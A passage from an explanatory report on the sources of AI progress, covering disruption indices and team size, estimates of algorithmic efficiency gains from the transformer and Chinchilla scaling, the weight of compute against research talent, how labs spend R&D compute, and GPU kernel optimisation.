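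Huang and Xie therefore proposed a second measure, the *one-reference disruption index*. It applies the original formula to each reference separately and averages the results, so a longer list no longer automatically lowers the score. Suppose a paper has two references, one famous and one obscure, and ten later papers cite the paper. Six of the ten also cite the famous reference, as do 30 other papers, so the score for that reference is (4 − 6) ÷ 40, or −0.05. One of those six also cites the obscure reference, and no other paper does, so the score for that reference is (9 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.8. The average is 0.375, whereas the original index gives −0.05.

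They tested both measures on six collections of work that experts had singled out. The results below show how often a randomly chosen paper from each collection scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. A useless measure would get 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1.

| Collection | Papers tested | Original index | One-reference index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
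| Test-of-time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

Conferences give test-of-time awards to papers that have proved influential years later. The original index did little better than chance at identifying these papers. The collection covers 12 conference series in areas such as computer vision, databases and software engineering, but leaves out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences. The Turing Award result rests on only 38 papers, so it is weak evidence by itself.

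With the new index, disruption rose with team size in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The size of the rise is unclear because Huang and Xie report about 0.06 in their main text but 0.019 in their supplement, a range of an eighth to two-fifths of the standard deviation among papers.

### Importance is not the same as disruption

Wu's group replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They showed that a reference can't produce a negative score on the new index unless it has more than half as many citations as the paper that cites it. Most reference lists contain many obscure works, so a famous paper will usually get a high score whether it overturned its field or extended it. The sodium paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 had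 negative scores on the original index, and 106 of those had positive scores on the new one.

This weakens the test on the six collections, because prizes reward important work of both kinds. Lin, Yang and Wu found that the original index also identified Nobel papers much better when they ignored the minus signs, with its score rising from 0.78 to 0.89 on the scale in the table. The new index scored 0.97. Huang and Xie showed that the number of references could not explain their results, but they did not report how well a simple citation count would have done. That comparison matters because papers by larger teams receive more citations on average, so an index that gives famous papers higher scores could rise with team size even if large teams were no more disruptive.

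Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with equal numbers of references (20, 30 or 40). At each length, papers by several authors were more likely than solo papers to be among the 5 per cent with the lowest disruption scores, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more. This is fairly good evidence that large teams do more of the work that develops existing ideas. It doesn't show that small teams do more of the work that disrupts them, since the comparison covered only the lowest scores. The two groups also disagree about whether the original score is linked to the length of the reference list. Lin, Yang and Wu found no consistent link, although both groups used the same database.

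The critics have shown that the original index is too sensitive to citation habits for the raw 2019 pattern to settle the question. But their replacement does not clearly separate disruption from fame, so it does not establish that large teams are more disruptive. The original index also may not capture what scientists mean by a breakthrough. To test this, Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, plan to ask immunologists which discoveries transformed their field and compare the answers with the scores.

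### Why the reversal does not cover patents and software

Huang and Xie studied only publications, and the other two parts of the 2019 study used different kinds of citation. Both applicants and government examiners add citations to patents. Wu and colleagues used only the applicants' citations, arguing that examiners cite competing inventions rather than the ones an inventor built on. When they tested this choice on patents from 2009, disruption fell with team size using applicants' citations but rose using examiners'.

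Software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, have no reference lists. Wu and colleagues therefore counted project A as citing project B if one of A's main programmers copied B's code while working on A. In the early version, only 26,900 of about 16 million projects entered the network, and 69 per cent of the projects they scored had the maximum score of 1. Long reference lists might distort the patent results too, since the formula is the same, but someone would have to repeat the balancing exercise on patents to find out. For software, the small network and the high share of maximum scores are bigger worries.

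### How far this applies to AI

These results are less reliable for AI than for most fields. Computing was one of the few areas where Wu and colleagues did not consistently find their pattern. Their database contained only journal articles, and AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. Fewer than 1 per cent of its AI articles had more than six authors, so they could learn almost nothing from it about groups the size of a modern laboratory. Huang and Xie put all papers with ten or more authors in one category, so their results do not distinguish a team of twelve from a team of five hundred.

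Author counts are also a poor guide to team size in AI, as the Llama 3 credits showed, and much of the most valuable work never becomes a paper. If an engineer writes a kernel that halves the cost of training and the company keeps it secret, no one can cite it.

When laboratories do publish, citations may reflect use rather than originality. Thousands of researchers may cite the report on a model because they used the model in experiments. If they don't also cite the earlier work the report cites, the report will score as disruptive on the index, even if the model is mostly a larger version of the last one.

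Near-simultaneous discoveries, which are common in AI, cause the opposite error. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes two groups of physicists who announced the same new particle on the same day in 1974 and cited each other. Later papers cited both, so two discoveries that transformed particle physics were ranked among the least disruptive 1 per cent. For AI methods, the compute-equivalent gain is a more direct measure of progress, because it depends on how well a method works and not on who cites it.

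## Did the gains come from a few large ideas or many small ones?

If most of the improvement in AI methods came from two or three large ideas, the people who had them may have been decisive. If it came from hundreds of small ones, organisations that can find, test and combine them should have the advantage. Researchers can tell these cases apart by estimating each idea's compute-equivalent gain, which is how much compute it saved.

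Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early measurement of efficiency gains in image recognition. They trained a series of well-known networks and counted the calculations each needed to match AlexNet. The saving built up over several designs: GoogleNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet, the most efficient by 2019, 44 times less. Such figures depend on small details of training. When Hernandez and Brown reduced the step size smoothly instead of in sudden drops, the measured gain often rose two- to fourfold.

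### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data go further each year:

L = A ÷ (N × e^(gY))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(hY))^β

L, N and D again stand for error, parameters and training tokens, and Y is years since a starting date. The rates g and h describe how quickly better methods make parameters and data more effective, and the other letters are constants. In the fit, any improvement that growth in N and D can't explain counts as the effect of better methods.

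On this basis, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gave a total gain of about 22,000-fold, or between 14 and 15 halvings. They called this extrapolation naive, and their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. Over the same period, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold.

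The method can't separate most ideas from one another, but Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer contributed a gain of a factor of 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7). That is about a fifth of the total when counted in halvings, so the rest would have come from other improvements.

### Removing one idea at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual ideas by *ablation*, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to measure its effect. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error.

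| Newer method | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimizer that uses a running record of past gradients | A simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a rule for how strongly a unit responds to its input | An older rule, GeLU | 1.17 |
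| Newer schedules for the step size | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The changes produced a smaller gain together than their separate gains would predict. Multiplying the separate figures for all the changes from the LSTM, an older network, to the modern transformer predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For four changes made after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold when calculated from fitted curves, or 2.7-fold from individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that testing changes separately is like putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in its original car because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

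One person can also find a small gain. Noam Shazeer, who helped design the transformer, was the sole author of the paper that introduced SwiGLU. But a gain of 1.17 in one model may shrink when other people's improvements are already in place. Testing this takes experiments, which organisations with plenty of compute and engineers can run more easily than a lone researcher.

### Ideas that become more valuable with scale

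Gundlach and colleagues could account for only about a 76-fold total gain in these small models, even after adding generous outside estimates for better data and other methods they had not tested. To explain the much larger historical estimate, they looked for *scale-dependent innovations*, methods whose compute-equivalent gain grows with compute.

The change from LSTMs to transformers was the largest they found. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is the main type of recurrent network that the transformer replaced. They trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted these curves:

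transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the error floor. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer's advantage rises roughly as C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

To reach an error 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much, and the curves imply about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. The advantage from later improvements to the transformer did not grow in this way. A transformer with its older components restored had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's.

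The other scale-dependent change corrected mistaken advice about how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei and Alec Radford, recommended using ten times the compute to train a model with about 5.4 times as many parameters on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and 21 colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in Kaplan's study and to some parameters that his team had not counted.

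The two recipes work about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but Kaplan's wastes more compute as budgets grow. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching from Kaplan's recipe to the other gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about a 7-fold gain at 10²³. These gains apply only if developers had been following Kaplan's recipe, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they were.

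Gundlach and colleagues then combined these results for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of what a typical notable model used in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

Gains multiply, so the shares have to come from logarithms. For the two large ideas together, the calculation is

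ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) = 7.17 ÷ 8.12 ≈ 0.88

In other words, a gain of 3,360 is about 11.7 doublings, and the two ideas supplied 10.3 of them.

This result also means that a steady trend can occur without new ideas. Suppose a developer trains a larger transformer every year and changes nothing else. Its methods will seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, even though they are the same as last year's. Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured may therefore have come from training transformers with more compute rather than from a stream of new ideas.

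### How reliable is the 88 per cent?

The largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure comes from extending the curves to roughly 100,000 times as much compute, so a small error in the exponents has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two ideas still supplied most of the gain throughout that range, so their share is more reliable than the total. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises an earlier version of the study, which put their share at 91 per cent, though for the larger compute budgets of 2025.

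Larger models provide some evidence. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used the translation results in the original transformer paper to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain over the best rivals. The upper figure comes from comparing one transformer with a group of rival networks working together, which makes the gain look bigger. Still, the transformers in that comparison used up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far more than any model Gundlach's group trained.

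The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers and few did the same for LSTMs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned recurrent network reached a lower error than transformers with equal compute. So the comparison shows how poorly the old LSTM scaled, but it doesn't show that attention was the only way to do better. Another design might have brought much of the same gain, though xLSTM's designers had years of transformer research to learn from.

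The 22,000-fold estimate is less well supported. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) objects that Ho and colleagues assumed every laboratory had equally good methods in any given year. If laboratories with better methods also choose to use more data, the model attributes some of the gains from methods to data and understates progress in methods. If better methods lead them to use less data, it overstates that progress. In one simulation, true progress of 45 per cent a year was estimated at 16.5 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in the second.

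Controlled experiments also suggest that extra data reduces error much faster than Ho's fit implies. From this, Whitfill roughly calculates that the estimated yearly rate of progress could be nine times too high. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Because growth compounds, a ninefold cut in the rate would reduce a 22,000-fold total gain to about 3-fold. So small a gain is hard to believe when the transformer alone seems to have produced at least a 20-fold gain on translation, and Whitfill did not present the ninefold figure as a firm correction. But the objection does mean that the 22,000-fold estimate can't be used to confirm the 3,360-fold one.

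Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 88 per cent share from their own experiments and estimates, so it doesn't depend on Ho's total. If Ho's total of 22,000 were correct, and small ideas supplied all of the difference, the two large ideas' share would fall to about 72 per cent.

The list may be missing a third large idea, the *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts, so the model can have far more parameters without a matching increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this gives a constant gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies, one that estimated a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimated 20 at 10²⁰. Both found that the gain grows with compute. With a gain of 7, the share of the original two ideas would drop to about 76 per cent, but the three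 together would supply about 97 per cent, so progress would look even more concentrated in large ideas.

### Better data and other missing gains

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and several people think data accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested it by training combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better models gave 3.7. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held only about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its makers trained a program to pick out the most useful text.

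This fits the finding that most changes to the transformer brought small gains, because the comparison starts in 2019, when the transformer was already in use. It also means organisations deserve more of the credit, since collecting and filtering text on this scale takes a lot of routine engineering and testing. But Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text. They also think newer model designs were valuable mainly because they let developers use more compute without training breaking down, a benefit that a measure of FLOP saved mostly misses.

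Post-training is missing as well. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably also depends on scale, since a model has to solve some problems before reinforcement learning can strengthen what worked. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

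Other research from 2026 has not settled how large the total gain is. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes only a 7.5-fold gain to improvements that developers shared, while frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found that estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten.

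Researchers still find useful small ideas. In November 2026, *Physics of Language Models* reported that one change to the transformer's design cut the tokens needed to train a model with 8 billion parameters by about 30 per cent, roughly a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency. The saving showed no sign of shrinking across the three model sizes tested. The paper notes that many methods are said to save 30 per cent or more, but that the saving often shrinks when they are compared with a well-tuned alternative. By its conversion, training one 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 42,000 GPU-hours, so few people could have checked the result alone.

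### Small groups and large computers

The evidence suggests that a few large ideas produced most of the gains, at least those from changes to model design and scaling before 2023. The groups that wrote the transformer and Chinchilla papers were far smaller than the teams behind finished models, so individuals may well have been decisive. But the same results show that most of the value of these ideas appeared only when companies spent heavily on compute. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, everything that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the transformer, gave a combined gain of less than 8×, so someone who trained only small models would have seen little of the progress that large companies saw.

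Scale also affects who can recognise a good idea. Sanderson and colleagues tested methods that they expected to help at large scale, but these made smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. A researcher with one GPU could easily discard such an idea, while a company could try it on models large enough for it to work.

Forethought draws a different lesson from the same pattern. It argues that by 2026, even a badly written transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers would almost certainly notice. If that is right, almost anyone who tried the design would eventually have seen its advantage as compute grew, and unusual insight was most valuable in 2017, when the advantage was still fairly small.

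## How much depends on computing power rather than on people?

If growing computing power makes good ideas easier to notice, it may also matter more than having them first. The best-known case for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which can use more and more computation eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' own understanding of a problem, "and by a large margin".

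His explanation starts with the falling price of computation. Computers don't get much faster during a typical research project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge, such as rules about chess positions or facts about the vocal tract. This helps at first, but it also makes the program more complicated and harder to scale up. A few years later, someone with much faster machines overtakes it with a simpler method.

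Sutton gave four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human chess strategy. Go programs succeeded in a similar way 20 years later, by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and sounds. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

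The main reply is that people still had to find the methods. Sutton partly concedes this when he writes that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". The transformer was one such means, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 it had cut the compute developers needed several hundredfold. In all of Sutton's examples, a general method eventually succeeded. He doesn't discuss general methods that used a lot of compute and failed, so readers can't judge from his essay how hard the good ones were to find. His lesson is mainly advice about which ideas to look for, and it could be true even if a few people found most of them.

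The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to hold. If current methods reach diminishing returns, somebody will have to invent new ones.

### What 809 models show

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to measure how much compute matters in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. They assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute, its release date, the company that made it, and whatever is peculiar to that model:

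ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

In this equation, y is the score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is the training compute. The term δ is the same for all models from the same period, so it captures methods that the whole field shares. The company effect, ν, is the same for all models from one developer, and ε is what remains for each model. The constants β₀ and β are fitted to the data. The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

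At the frontier, they attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute. The best model at the start of their period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 per cent, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 per cent. That is a rise of 2.5 on the equation's performance scale. Extra compute contributed 2.9, so it alone could account for the entire improvement. Shared methods added 0.7 and the change of company added 0.3, but 1.3 was lost because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

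The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is doubtful, though. OpenAI has not published it, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, even the upper ends of those ranges give only about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a seventh of the figure Mertens and colleagues used. With that lower figure and the same β, compute would still have contributed about 2.3 of the 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any estimates from the source of the 4 × 10²⁷ figure, and compute remained the largest contributor.

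Compute explains much less when the comparison includes ordinary models. Across all 809 models, it accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between companies accounted for 14 to 18 per cent. Another 47 per cent was specific to individual models.

### Why a company effect does not measure talent

A company effect can be expressed as a saving in compute:

factor = 10^(ν ÷ β)

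Nvidia's effect of 1.41 means that a small developer would have needed about 61 times as much compute as Nvidia to reach the same score (10^(1.41 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 61). Microsoft's factor was almost as high, and DeepSeek's was only 2.3.

These figures don't measure how good each company's researchers are. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek were too uncertain to distinguish statistically from those of small developers, yet few people in the industry would conclude that these four companies' researchers are no better than those at small developers. Mertens and colleagues say a company effect may include fine-tuning, high-quality data, good engineering and the use of teacher models, which are stronger models whose answers a developer uses to train a weaker one.

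Teacher models can make a company look far more efficient than it is. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, one of the efficient small models in the study, by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left to imitate the original. The study lists Minitron's training compute as about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. By the usual formula, the larger model would have used that much on its first 28 billion tokens, so the figure can't include the compute used to train the teacher. It also leaves out failed experiments, so a company can appear efficient because it used a lot of compute before the final run.

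Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, date and company, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on a test of difficult mathematics. A company's staff doesn't change that much from one model to the next, so most of this spread probably comes from specialisation, choices about data and fine-tuning, and luck.

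The compute effect also partly reflects people's work. Investors give more money to companies whose researchers they trust, and those companies then buy more chips. The regression counts the resulting gains as an effect of compute, although the researchers helped attract the money and systems engineers made the larger training runs possible. So the study shows that frontier models got better mainly because developers trained them with more compute, but it doesn't show that other people could have achieved the same results with the same chips.

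The sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, because the data did not cover the compute such models use while they work on an answer. When Mertens's group added ten of them, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch expected training compute to start growing again, partly because companies had kept building data centres.

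### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A laboratory with too few chips might try to compensate with more researchers, or better ones. Economists describe such trade-offs with a *production function*, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common choice is a function with a constant *elasticity of substitution*, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute and research labour have equal weights, it is

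R = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

R is research output, K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of research labour, and σ is the elasticity. Set K, L and R all to 1 at the start. Now suppose the laboratory hires ten times as many researchers but buys no more chips. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and output becomes

R = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8

If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and output becomes

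R = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3

The difference is much greater for larger increases.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can never double its output, however many researchers it hires, because they end up waiting for chips. A laboratory with a fixed staff can't double its output either, however many chips it adds. The inputs are *complements* when the elasticity is below 1, meaning that whichever is scarce holds back the other, and *substitutes* when it is above 1.

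In the formula, one researcher who does the work of ten counts the same as ten ordinary researchers, so outstanding people run into the same limit if they only think or write code faster. Someone who chooses better experiments may avoid this limit, because each chip then produces more useful results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies keep their costs down, the elasticity shows up in how strongly they respond:

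ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The estimate was 2.58. Companies had shifted so heavily towards compute as it became cheaper that the two looked like close substitutes.

In their second version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of a frontier model. What matters then is the number of such experiments a laboratory can afford:

E = x × (research compute ÷ compute of the main training run)

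If both kinds of compute grow tenfold, a laboratory has ten times as much for research but can afford no more of these experiments than before. The factor x allows for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. If they can predict full-size results from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. (A researcher who found a way to make reliable predictions from runs ten times smaller would therefore help as much as ten times the research compute.)

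This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they get more experiments. The two versions give different results because the price of a single calculation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, the first version implies that they bought more because it had become cheaper, while the second implies that they paid more for something they couldn't do without.

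Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments for every company in every year, though the second version is meant to measure how companies respond to changes in the cost of those experiments. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit means little. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu say their results were qualitatively similar in every check, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first version gave 0.89, just within the range for complements.

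A year later, both economists co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven others (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review from the same month, calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Tadepalli left the role of experimental compute to future research.

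Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give teams random amounts of labour and compute to find out how much progress depends on each, though this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

They also explain how to estimate the effect of a small change without knowing the elasticity. If a company spends sensibly, the last dollar it spends on researchers should buy as much progress as the last dollar it spends on chips. Increasing an input by 1 per cent then raises research output by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. On that basis, 10 per cent more researchers would increase output by about 3 per cent. This method doesn't work for a tenfold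 increase, whose effect depends heavily on the elasticity.

Chinese companies offer a rough test of how much computing power matters, since American export controls limit their access to the best chips. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap with leading Western models despite significant compute constraints, and that some of their technical advances are now industry standards. Epoch AI acknowledges that scarcity can push researchers towards risky ideas that save compute, while a company planning an enormous training run has more to lose if such an idea fails. But it adds that a company with more compute can also test more ideas and check whether they work at scale.

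Catching up is also easier than leading, as how quickly DeepSeek matched o1 suggests. A follower can even train on a leader's answers. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to do this. The Chinese record therefore shows that skilled researchers can get close to the frontier with less compute, but it is weaker evidence that they could move it forward.

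### Where the compute goes

Laboratories use most of their research and development (R&D) compute before the final training run begins. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares an earlier estimate for OpenAI with figures that two Chinese companies published when they went public.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
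|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, for artificial training data, and for models that the companies never released. These figures are estimates. Epoch AI based the OpenAI total on press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and had to guess that OpenAI had spread its research costs over two years. MiniMax's higher share falls to about 12 per cent if a single family of video models is excluded. The figures also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

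Even so, this division of spending suggests that good judgement about experiments is worth a lot. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final runs in 2024. If better choices had cut that by a tenth, OpenAI would have saved about $450 million, almost as much as all its final runs cost. Acting on that judgement is also expensive, because researchers at the frontier can't tell which of their ideas work without running many large tests.

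Anthropic's more recent accounts show that it also spent more on compute for research than for serving customers, but they don't separate experiments from final training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026. At least 66 per cent went to training, research and internal use. Internal use includes running Claude for Anthropic's staff, so some of what companies count as research compute now runs AI systems that do part of the researchers' work.

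No laboratory has enough chips for every experiment its researchers want to run. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, described how it rations them in *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* in October 2026. Its scheduling program uses time budgets, divides the chips by fair shares, and makes jobs take turns, to put the most valuable research first while keeping the chips busy.

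Large companies also ration compute, even for famous researchers. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to work on Gemini. Less than two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (October 2026), Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards, though the timing doesn't prove that the cut made him leave.

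## How much can one low-level programmer save?

When a laboratory has too few chips, making a kernel twice as fast is worth as much, for that part of the work, as doubling the number of chips. One programmer can sometimes achieve that speedup because chips calculate much faster than they can fetch data, so a badly written kernel leaves them waiting for data most of the time.

### Why memory limits speed

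The figures for Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used to train language models, show how large the gap is. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, a paper about a fast attention kernel, put its top speed for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers at 989 trillion operations a second. Its main memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. To keep the chip busy, a kernel therefore needs

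989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 operations per byte

If it does fewer, memory sets the pace:

highest possible speed = memory speed × operations per byte

Suppose a kernel adds two long lists of 16-bit numbers. Each addition moves six bytes (two numbers in and one out), so the kernel does a sixth of an operation per byte. Even a perfectly written kernel can't exceed 0.56 trillion operations a second, about 0.06 per cent of the chip's top speed.

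Matrix multiplication is more promising because it uses each number many times. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations. If the kernel moves each number only once, it moves 6n² bytes, so it does n ÷ 3 operations per byte. With n = 4,096, that is 1,365, which is more than enough. But each table takes up about 34 million bytes, and the fast memory beside each of the H100's 132 processors holds only about 230,000, so the programmer has to cut the work into pieces that fit.

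### From plain Python to tuned code

This kind of work can bring enormous gains when the original program is poor. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) of MIT took a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers and improved it step by step on the same 18-core server.

| Version | Running time in seconds | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 21,042 | | 1 |
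| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3 | 385 |
| All 18 cores working at once | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 |
| Tiling | 1.74 | 1.7 | About 12,100 |

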